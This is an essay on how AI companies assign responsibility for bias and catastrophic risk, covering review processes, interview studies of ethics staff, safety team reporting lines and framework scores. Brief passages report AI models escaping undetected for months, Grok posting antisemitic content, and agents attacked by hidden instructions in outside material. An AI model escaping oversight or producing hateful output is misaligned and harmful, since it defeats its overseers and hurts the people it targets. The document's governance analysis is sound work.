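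The staff then send the ratings to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance and recommend release. They must show that the dangerous capabilities now rate no higher than medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a safe release. The officers or their delegates make the final decision, and could still count the bias as part of the remaining risk. Microsoft doesn't name these officers in the framework, but Smith and Scott are likely candidates because they lead the council. According to Montgomery, Scott was among those pressing for speed in 2022.

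The tool for ranking applicants needs its own review. It could affect people's livelihoods, so it meets the Office of Responsible AI's definition of a sensitive use, and the office would advise the team on building it. This review should give the biased assessments their closest scrutiny. Microsoft handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases in the year to June 2026. Nearly 30% were systems it was building for particular customers, so a bank that commissioned a hiring tool from Microsoft could get a review too. A bank that built its own tool on Foundry would depend mainly on its own tests and Microsoft's documentation.

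Microsoft would probably release the imagined model in stages, as it did with MAI-Thinking-1, which it offered to selected customers before opening a public preview in August 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, written for the first stage, has no acceptable-use policy and refers readers to a technical paper for the safety evaluations. If the imagined model's card were as brief, a customer might miss the warning about bias.

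### Does one review cover both?

Microsoft's programme covers both biased output and dangerous capabilities, but only some dangerous capabilities have a fixed threshold that can stop a release. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the framework in February 2026 but has not yet set thresholds for them.

Some of Microsoft's product reviews come closer to combining responsible-AI and frontier safety work. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, the sensitive-use reviewers worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks, including attacks that hide instructions in outside material. The product refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics. Microsoft AI's product page for MAI-Thinking-1 has a single safety chart that covers both cyber harm and hate.

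Microsoft's case for treating bias differently is that bias depends heavily on how people use a model and on local laws and norms. A tendency that does little damage in a poem may be illegal in a hiring tool. However, Eloundou and colleagues found that training can also reduce bias. Few customers could repeat that training themselves, so Microsoft could set a threshold for bias in the model itself, although agreeing on the number would be hard.

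### xAI and the Kim lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026, saying xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now heads a think tank on AI safety. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, he feared that Grok might incite discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* also lists safety and discriminatory bias among his concerns. At many companies, warnings about discrimination and warnings about weapons would have gone to different teams.

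Kim argues in the complaint that he was proved right in July 2025, when Grok compared itself to Hitler in antisemitic posts on the social network X. The episode supports his warning about hateful output but has no bearing on weapons. xAI apologised at the time and blamed a code update, not the underlying model. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same TechCrunch article, quotes the complaint as saying that Kim then worked on evaluating Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies. If so, at least one person at xAI was testing for bias that summer, though perhaps only because of a public failure.

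xAI and SpaceX had not commented on the lawsuit when 凤凰网科技 published its summary. These reports all describe the same complaint, so their agreement does not make Kim's allegations any stronger. In October 2026 Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported that a Korean engineer formerly at xAI, apparently Kim, had testified about Grok's risks and his dismissal at a New York City Council hearing.

xAI's own earlier statements concern severe risks more than bias. In 2023 it named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. In a draft risk framework in February 2025, it said it intended to appoint risk owners, for example for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Those plans date from before the merger with SpaceX and may have changed. Neither they nor the lawsuit reveals how many people at xAI work on safety or whom they report to, and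 the company may have teams that neither mentions.

### Who answers for each risk

| Company | Bias | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No named person or post found | The Responsible Scaling Officer, together with the chief executive |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton, as head of the wider programme | Crampton for the programme, unnamed Executive Officers for the release decision |
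| xAI | No named person or post found | Risk owners planned in 2025, without names |

Crampton comes closest to being a single named person accountable for both responsible AI and frontier safety, but her formal power over releases is limited. Under Microsoft's framework, she reviews changes to the company's practices, while the Executive Officers decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's scaling officer has a narrower job but more say over releases.

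The difference also affects how employees can report problems. Anthropic staff who think the company is breaking its scaling policy can report it anonymously to the officer or to an executive outside the officer's reporting line, and Anthropic must investigate. That procedure doesn't apply to a complaint that Claude discriminates, unless the complaint also involves a breach of the policy. Microsoft invites employees to use one set of channels to report concerns about any part of its AI governance, anonymously if they wish, and promises to protect them from retaliation.

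## What interviews with ethics and safety staff found

A company can have a risk office, a published policy and a channel for complaints without changing its products. Sociologists have long studied this kind of decoupling. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly to win approval from outsiders, while daily work continues much as before. For example, a head teacher may announce a programme to improve lessons but seldom visit classrooms to check whether teachers follow it.

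*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to technology companies. It drew on later work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who distinguished *policy-practice decoupling*, in which staff don't do what the policy requires, from *means-ends decoupling*, in which they follow the policy but it has little effect on the problem it was meant to solve. Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling to be more common where results are hard to measure, as they are with fairness.

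The two forms of decoupling call for different evidence. If a company requires an ethics review before every launch, an investigator could detect policy-practice decoupling by comparing the list of launches with the list of completed reviews. Even if every product had a review, the investigator would still need to know whether the reviews changed anything. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) proposes counting how often a company approves product updates that exceed a limit on a bias measure. Dozens of these approvals with no recorded reasons would be strong evidence that the reviews were not changing decisions. A single one would prove little, because managers may have good reasons for rejecting advice.

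Outsiders rarely see records of this kind, so researchers have interviewed the staff. Interviews can show where people think a process fails and why, but not how often it fails.

### Whom the researchers interviewed

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork in the industry and interviews with "ethics owners", most of whom were responsible for ethics in their company. They were supposed to bring outside criticism into the company, but they tended to answer it with methods that engineers already trusted, such as checklists and software that measures bias. Metcalf and colleagues feared that companies would come to see ethics as a task they could finish.

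*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that organisations mostly acted on responsible AI only under outside pressure, above all from bad press. Of the 26 people interviewed, 11 volunteered for responsible-AI work on top of their ordinary jobs. Ali and colleagues, who also observed talks and training events, found that ethics staff relied on persuasion because they had little formal power. Ahlawat and colleagues found that measuring a problem was much easier for such staff than getting it fixed.

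In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied red teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it fail. They concluded that employers often limited what the testers could look for and what happened to their findings.

| Study | People | Date | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Published 2019 | Companies with more than 1,000 staff and a large presence in California |
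| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Interviews in late 2019 | 19 organisations, with 21 of the 26 people in the United States |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Published 2023 | Mostly technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 staff or more |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | Interviews from February to July 2023 | Eight technology companies, all interviewees in the United States |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 | Published 2025 | Companies, universities and government projects in China |

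The samples are small, and the researchers found many interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and their experiences may have differed from those of the people who agreed. The studies don't name employers, so readers can't check the accounts against events at a particular company or tell whether several interviewees are describing the same team.

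The interviews mostly leave out the managers who turned down the ethics staff's advice. A product manager might say that a proposed change cost too much for what it achieved. The staff's successes are also hard to see because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

### Influence without authority

Ethics staff usually did not own a product and could not stop one. An applied scientist interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's employer had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. If the account is accurate, the company followed its procedure even though the findings were unlikely to affect the launch, which would be an example of means-ends decoupling.

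Ethics staff lacked authority, so they had to persuade product teams. One interviewee, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, found out who had the most influence on a product team before he presented his results. Another, Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Ethics staff spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so the same fault could get careful attention in one product and none in another.

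Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. This was an informal check, but it suggests that such teams can be much better known outside a company than inside it.

Some staff did not want more power. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought their job was to supply accurate information and that product managers should weigh it against cost and usefulness. But participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews wanted various people and committees to be able to veto AI systems without being overruled. These participants had chosen to attend a responsible-AI session, so they were probably keener on the idea than most employees.

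### What a reorganisation destroys

Influence that depends on personal relationships is easy to lose. An ethics specialist may spend months getting to know a product manager, who starts asking for advice while a design can still change. A reorganisation may then move that manager to other work. The successor doesn't know the specialist, has a launch date to meet and may ask for a review only when the model is finished. By then the specialist can recommend little more than small corrections, and the new team may come to see ethics staff as a source of delay.

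The interviews support parts of this account better than the account as a whole. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees complained of frequent reorganisations, but the most detailed example comes from an intern, James, who had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what earlier colleagues had learned, which would have helped him avoid repeating their projects. The claim that reorganisations also break up working relationships is the researchers' own inference, but a reasonable one, because Rakova and colleagues found that people's ability to resolve ethical disputes often depended on a network of trusted colleagues.

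Losing a senior supporter can do more damage than losing a contact on a product team. Ahlawat and colleagues found that particular executives had secured staff and money for ethics teams and backed them in disputes with product leaders. One interviewee said the teams' work could be "wiped out overnight". Several participants lost their jobs before or after their interviews, which took place while Microsoft and Meta were cutting their teams.

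Written procedures offer some protection. If a company requires a risk assessment before release, a new product manager has to complete one even if they know nobody on the ethics team. Ahlawat and colleagues describe teams that began with optional reviews, learned from them and later won leaders' support for making them compulsory. They also describe teams that built bias measures into the software their company used to test product changes, so engineers saw the results without asking.

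### How product metrics crowd out other harms

Technology companies often judge a team by a few numbers, such as revenue, monthly users or time spent on a service. Staff call the most important one the "North Star" metric. When a team postpones a launch to reduce bias, it can see the lost revenue or use in its quarterly results. The benefit is harder to measure because it consists of harm that did not happen to people the team may never hear from.

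Ethics staff had to justify their proposals in terms of the company's existing goals. To show that his employer should deliberately slow down some activity on its platform, James's team needed evidence that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting. He never saw such evidence while he worked there, so the company had no financial reason to change.

Measuring fairness doesn't by itself make a product fairer. When a person interviewed by Ali and colleagues recommended fairness software, engineers asked him what score they had to reach, and often neither the law nor research gave an answer. At another company, an ethics team added a fairness measure to the standard product tests, but a member of the team told Ahlawat and colleagues that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another."

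Ethics staff could persuade product teams to make a change by arguing that it was legally necessary, would improve the product for users or would end a public crisis. The legal argument worked best. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of executive disagreement.

Relying on the law also narrowed the work. One team studied how to explain AI decisions to users until its managers moved it to compliance, much as Meta had shifted its Responsible AI team towards legal questions. A product manager said that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version a company can release.

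### Who takes the risk of speaking up

When no procedure requires someone to raise a problem, an individual has to decide whether to do it. Anyone who does may become known for delaying a launch that colleagues' promotions depend on. Waiting is tempting because the harm is uncertain and someone else may notice it. But the longer the person waits, the more disruptive a delay will be and the less welcome the warning.

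Rakova and colleagues describe volunteers who investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Some risked their careers, and many struggled to get credit for it in their performance reviews. In several cases the company set up a full-time team only after the volunteers had found something. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left partly because he expected to be the one to discover a serious fault just before or after a launch. He felt under pressure to deliver bad news about decisions that belonged to more senior people, and he saw no protection for anyone who did so.

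Ali and colleagues argue that this burden falls most heavily on people from marginalised groups, who may feel a stronger duty to object because they have experienced discrimination. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. The 25 interviews explain why people felt exposed, but they are too few to establish whether companies punish some groups more often than others.

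Evidence about formal whistleblowers suggests that such fears are reasonable, at least in serious cases. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that whistleblowing damaged career prospects in 43–57% of its cases. Cases well known enough to study probably involve unusually bitter disputes, so the figure is weak evidence about the risk of objecting in an ordinary product meeting.

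### Changes since 2023

The earliest interviews took place before ChatGPT and before many companies had formal AI reviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the older studies, individual advocates usually improvised tests for bias. From 2023, researchers more often found specialist jobs, regular testing and standard documentation. Some employees' performance targets included the quality of their documentation.

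Some of this apparent progress could come from researchers interviewing different kinds of people. In one study in the review, Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. The findings of Metcalf and colleagues and of Rakova and colleagues are therefore best read as describing the period in which they were made.

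More procedures do not necessarily mean less decoupling, since a decoupled company would have procedures too. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners still lacked training and support, that teams were sometimes unsure who was responsible for documentation, and that some feared documentation was becoming an exercise in compliance. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they see industry practice up close but are also connected to one of the companies concerned. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, so the research is better evidence of what practitioners do and think than of which practices reduce harm.

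Red teaming shows how a formal practice can become much less effective. Ren and colleagues found that companies usually brought in testers after building a system, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. In one project, testers broke into an AI weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. Leaders wanted the "blue team", the staff defending the system, to win, so they ordered the testers to stop. In another case, a tester checked whether a government chatbot would repeat terms from an official list of four to five thousand sensitive ones. An engineer at a third organisation said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would go after another company.

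These organisations carried out tests, so they had a policy and followed it. The weather project suggests means-ends decoupling, because managers stopped the testers after the testers found something important. The sample limits how far the finding applies. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, several were university researchers, and all worked in China, where content rules shape much of the testing. Ren and colleagues studied harm to users and did not examine tests for weapons or cyberattack capabilities.

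### Do the findings apply to frontier safety staff?

Researchers have paid far less attention to how much influence frontier safety staff have. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) comes fairly close to addressing this. Its interviews in August and September 2025 included questions about decisions to deploy models but dealt mainly with whether AI would automate AI research. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed experts, including employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, about what AI laboratories should do, but not about whether their own employers listened to them. Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community in 2024, but according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions rather than teams inside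 companies.

Most public evidence about these teams' influence therefore comes from people who resigned or protested, including the former OpenAI staff who complained about computing power and limits on publication. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", signed by several current and former employees of frontier companies. One advantage of public statements over anonymous interviews is that they often name the company and the decision, so the company can respond. But satisfied employees seldom publish letters about their employer, so these statements don't show how common the complaints are.

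Reorganisations probably harm frontier safety teams in a similar way. OpenAI has repeatedly changed the leaders and structure of its frontier safety teams, whose work depends on colleagues who control unreleased models and computing power. Frontier safety researchers often have the same training as the model builders, so they may find those colleagues easier to persuade than a philosopher or social scientist would.

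The problem with metrics applies only partly to frontier safety teams. A dangerous-capability threshold gives engineers the kind of pass mark they requested from Ali and colleagues' interviewee but couldn't get. If the company has promised to pause when a model crosses the threshold, the safety team doesn't have to prove that pausing will save money. But someone still has to choose the threshold and interpret unclear results, and prevented catastrophes, like prevented discrimination, don't show up in the quarterly figures.

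The personal risk may be greater for frontier safety staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that employees may keep quiet when everyone gains from a release or a rise in the company's value, and that confidentiality agreements and fear of legal trouble add to the pressure. This argument is based on research on other groups, not on interviews with frontier staff.

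Formal protection for employees who raise safety concerns is uneven. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees report possible breaches and ask for summaries of test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the framework for not guaranteeing anonymity or freedom from retaliation, though other company policies may do so. The California report noted in 2025 that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported it might not qualify for protections that cover only reports of illegal conduct.

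## Reporting lines: closeness to the builders against independence from them

A company can change who manages a team, what the team can see or what it can stop without changing the other two. An organisation chart records only the first, though readers often take it as a guide to all three. Suppose a bank's fraud investigators and its customer researchers both report to the head of retail banking. The chart shows them side by side, but the investigators can look at every transaction and freeze an account on their own authority, while the researchers see survey answers and can't stop anything.

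The manager of an AI risk team controls budgets and promotions and decides how hard to press unwelcome findings higher up. The team's position also depends on its decision rights over training and release, and on its access to unreleased models, training records, launch plans and what people pick up from working near the engineers. When companies announce a reorganisation, they usually name the new manager but don't describe the team's access or decision rights.

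### The three lines model

Many companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk according to the *three lines model*, formerly called "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and must manage its risks. The second line gives them expert help but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks how well the arrangement works and reports to the board. In a bank, a loan officer belongs to the first line and the credit-risk department to the second.

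*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could use the three lines of defense model. First-line responsibility begins with the manager of each AI product at a large technology company, or with the researcher who leads a project at a smaller laboratory. It rises from there to the chief technology officer or the chief scientist. These people have to identify risks, estimate how likely and how severe they are, reduce them (for example, by retraining a model or restricting access to it) and tell the board how much risk remains. The company Schuett describes also has a chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee.

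Responsible-AI and frontier safety teams do second-line work when they test a model that other people built and advise on its release. A researcher who trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is helping to make the product, which is first-line work. The safety organisations at OpenAI and DeepMind have done both. To create a fully independent second line, either company would have to separate colleagues who now share tools and knowledge.

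As Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, internal auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. "Internal audit" here therefore doesn't cover every check a company carries out on itself. Internal auditors examine the company's risk management more than the product. If a company had promised to test every model without its safeguards before release, its auditors could check whether the testers received the right version in time and whether executives received the testers' report unaltered. They wouldn't need to repeat the tests.

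Schuett expects auditors to find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and give whistleblowers someone to report to. Schuett also notes that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on individual auditors being able to recognise bad practices.

Critics of the wider model have had more evidence to draw on, because banks were using versions of it before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Arndorfer and Minto, whose 2015 critique Schuett summarises, found that first-line staff often had reason to put profit before safety, and that second-line staff were too close to the first line, came to share its appetite for risk, and often lacked the expertise to challenge it. Other critics complain of bureaucracy, or argue that dividing responsibility among several people leaves nobody really responsible.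 Schuett takes these complaints seriously but doesn't think they invalidate the model. Proposals for a fourth or fifth line have won little support.

The model's popularity is much better documented than its benefits. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% reported that their organisation followed it, though the figure leaves out respondents who had never heard of it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence is a survey of 37 chief auditors at German multinationals, which covers only internal audit. It found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but perceived risk is not actual harm. Findings from banks may not carry over to AI developers, which do far more research and sell a technology with many more uses.

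### The argument for embedding

Supporters of embedding argue that safety staff belong inside the research organisation. They reason that a fault is easiest to fix while a model is still in training, and that people who work beside the builders hear about faults first, which lets them get the faults fixed.

The timing argument is hard to dispute for faults that appear early. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, relied on it when he moved the safety teams, and TNW contrasts the arrangement he wanted with one in which safety is a final checkpoint before launch. But some dangers can't be measured until the model is finished or customers connect it to other software. Somebody still has to test at the end, and an embedded team that helped design a safeguard has a stake in finding that it works.

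Embedded staff probably hear more. TNW, in setting out the case for OpenAI's changes, observed that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them. But access doesn't require a shared manager, since a company can let outside testers read the training records and attend the builders' meetings. Supporters of embedding can reply that formal access helps only people who know what to ask for. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, DeepMind's responsibility staff similarly feared that seeing less of the Gemini developers' work would make it harder to ask the right research questions.

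The step from hearing about a fault to getting it fixed is the weakest. For example, embedded testers might find, nine days before a launch, that a model gives usable help with a cyberattack and that retraining it will take three weeks. Their head of research, who decides their promotions, may have promised the launch date to the chief executive. The result then depends heavily on who holds that post. A head of research who takes the finding seriously can act faster than any outsider, because he or she controls the schedule and the engineers, but one who doesn't can keep the finding inside the department.

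### The argument for independence

The opposing argument is that people who succeed by releasing models will tend to underrate the danger of releasing them, and that staff who report to them will soften their findings. Checkers who report to someone else won't have to, and they can still learn enough to judge the model, so the company should keep them outside research.

The history of banking supports the claim about incentives, but a team that leaves the research department to escape the release schedule may face the same schedule in its new department. John Montgomery told Microsoft's Ethics and Society team in 2022 that the pressure for speed came from the chief executive and the chief technology officer.

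A separate manager does not guarantee frank reports either. Jen Gennai and her reviewers already worked outside Google's research division when, according to the New York Times, she removed their recommendation against releasing Bard. She disputes that account.

The most serious objection is to the claim that outside checkers can still learn enough. Zhivitskaya, one of the critics Schuett cites, warned that a second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. In the nine-day example, an outside team might have received the model that same morning and could still have been setting up its tests on launch day. It would have been free to object to the launch, but with little evidence to support its objection.

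The two arguments are largely compatible, because one is mainly about information and the other mainly about management. A company could seat its testers among the builders, give them full access to unreleased models, and have someone outside research decide their pay. The testers would then answer to two managers, which is awkward and slow. They would also still need the right to delay a launch, or at least to take a dispute to the board, since neither access to the model nor an independent manager gives them that right.

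### OpenAI and Google in the summer of 2026

OpenAI and Google moved safety staff in opposite directions. In July OpenAI put its safety teams under research, and in August Google decided to move DeepMind's responsibility unit into global affairs, which handles lobbying. Critics of OpenAI's move worried about the teams' power to delay a product, while the staff at Google worried about their independence and their access to the builders' work.

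| | OpenAI's safety teams | Google's responsibility unit |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Less independent of the builders | More independent of the builders, less independent of the lobbyists |
| Information | Probably better | Probably worse |
| Decision rights | No reported change | No reported change |

Under the three lines model, a chief research officer belongs to the first line. OpenAI therefore put people who check AI models under people who build them, which the three lines model is meant to prevent. Google moved its checkers away from the builders, as the three lines model recommends, but put them in a lobbying department, which has its own interest in making Google's AI models look safe. That department is a poor substitute for a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

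Staying in DeepMind would not have shielded the unit from commercial pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the laboratory's restructuring followed model delays and several prominent departures. 赵, in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, a Chinese article drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote that the newest flagship Gemini model was already months behind its planned June release. Alphabet's shares fell by 4% to 5% after the news, so the laboratory's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had strong reasons to hurry. The unit's staff may still have been right that they would learn more there.

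Both entries in the information row are forecasts. Chen promised OpenAI's safety staff an earlier role in decisions, but nobody has reported whether they got it. Google denied that its change would affect its safety programmes, but the statement that Blueprint for Free Speech quotes does not mention the unit's access to the builders' work.

OpenAI's arrangement has since had one test. In August TNW suggested watching whether OpenAI would announce its next pause itself or leave someone else to discover it. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cyber risk. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also disclosed the suspension of training that began later that month.

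OpenAI's leaders were therefore still hearing bad news, acting on it and publishing it. This was an easy test because it came so soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the earlier structure had a poor record on the same danger. TNW reports that the models' escape went on for months before anyone caught it, and the Preparedness team had its own head for at least part of that time. Google has produced no comparable result since its decision.

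OpenAI's move towards the builders and Google's move away from them both drew criticism. Both sets of critics can be right, because OpenAI's were objecting to a loss of independence and Google's staff to a loss of closeness. On the available evidence, OpenAI gave up some independence for information that it will probably gain, which is a reasonable trade if someone outside research can overrule a decision to release. Google's decision looks more like a loss, because the unit will probably have less information about the builders' work and its new manager has a conflict of interest. Evidence that Google had given the unit a formal power to delay releases would reverse that judgment.

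### What the companies have put in writing

Outsiders can check decision rights most easily when a company publishes them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

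The researchers scored each criterion against a checklist, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of risk governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

| Company | Risk governance | Overall |
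|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 18% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 75% for governance, and its lead over the median would be larger there than in any other area. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, most companies could improve their governance scores without waiting for new research.

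The scores measure only what companies' frameworks say, so a company with strong private practices and a vague framework will do badly, and one that breaks its promises can do well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also didn't judge whether a promised process was any good, so a company could earn credit for hiring auditors even if they were incompetent. SaferAI had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, write its framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's second place. All the scores predate the moves of summer 2026, and Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy.

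Read against the three lines model, the detailed scores show that companies have been much more willing to commit to a decision process than to say who owns the risk. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to proceed with a model. On risk ownership, Microsoft led with 75% because it delegates authority to designated senior executives, while seven companies scored 10% or less.

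Second-line posts and committees were rarer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, though the researchers couldn't tell whether that person makes first-line decisions or challenges them. Eight companies scored zero for having such an executive. Only G42 had a dedicated risk committee of managers. No company had a central function to coordinate all its work on AI risk, and NVIDIA came closest with 50%.

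OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but only 50% for the group's power to challenge managers, because the company's leaders can decide without the group. It also scored 90% for board oversight. Under the framework, the board may reverse a decision by OpenAI's leaders or require a different course. That power matters more now that the safety teams report to research, because it lets people outside the department stop a release, though it does little good if a disputed finding never reaches the board.

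Google DeepMind has less in writing. It scored 0% for a management risk committee, even though its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews safety assessments. The researchers found its references to governance bodies too vague to earn much credit. Such rankings also depend on what the raters count. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind overall in this rating, but AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Even so, a unit that leaves the lab has few published rules to rely on if its access to models declines.

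Commitments to internal audit were scarce too. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored 0%, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. Microsoft scored highest, with 50% for placing its framework under the company's independent internal audit, although it was unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure. Anthropic did better on outside review, with 75% for roughly annual third-party checks, but these were limited to procedure.

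Schuett notes that the large technology companies appear to have internal auditors, and Alphabet is one of those companies. To find out whether moving the responsibility unit reduced the unit's access to models, Alphabet's auditors could compare the date each Gemini model was ready for testing with the date the unit received it, before and after the move. Google DeepMind's framework does not commit anyone to making that comparison.

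## Does the organisation chart show which risks come first?

Commentators who infer a company's priorities from its structure rely on an argument they seldom state in full. They assume that senior leaders handle the risks a company takes most seriously. They add that, at this level, catastrophic risks have named owners and thresholds that can stop a release, while bias has neither. They also assume that only priority explains this difference, and conclude that companies put catastrophic risks first.

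The argument has some merit because thresholds can be expensive. A company that promises to hold back any model that could help someone make a weapon may lose months of revenue by keeping that promise. Few companies would accept that loss for a risk they thought trivial. But the conclusion needs all three premises, and each has problems.

### What OpenAI has put in writing

The premise about owners and thresholds is the easiest to check. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document supplements OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and is separate from Microsoft's framework of the same title.

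OpenAI's framework covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It addresses severe harm, which includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. Ordinary discrimination would rarely qualify, however large the total losses. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected 40,000 women over two years and each lost $30,000 in pay, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but they would come from thousands of separate decisions rather than one incident.

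OpenAI has settled thresholds for two of the four catastrophic risks, cyber offence and CBRN, with three risk tiers for each. The middle CBRN tier applies to a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. There are also three tiers for loss of control, though OpenAI describes most of them as exploratory. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand.

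The framework also makes no individual responsible for any of the four risks. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

Proposals to change the framework may come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process. Significant changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI had a head of ethics at the time, but she could propose changes only if she counted as executive leadership. By August the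 list was out of date, because the head of Safety Systems had left and the head of Preparedness had a new role.

OpenAI doesn't mention bias in this framework, and none of its public documents appears to name a person or team responsible for it. Someone there works on bias, since OpenAI published the study of how ChatGPT responds to different users' names, but an outsider can't tell who has to act on the results.

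The contrast between catastrophic risks and bias is therefore much clearer in their thresholds than in who is responsible for them. At OpenAI, cyber and CBRN risks have thresholds and a formal route to the board. Manipulation has a route to the board but no thresholds, and bias has neither. OpenAI does not publicly name an owner for any risk. At Microsoft, Natasha Crampton is responsible for the programme that covers both bias and weapons, but only weapons risks have a threshold that can stop a release.

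### What the law requires companies to assign

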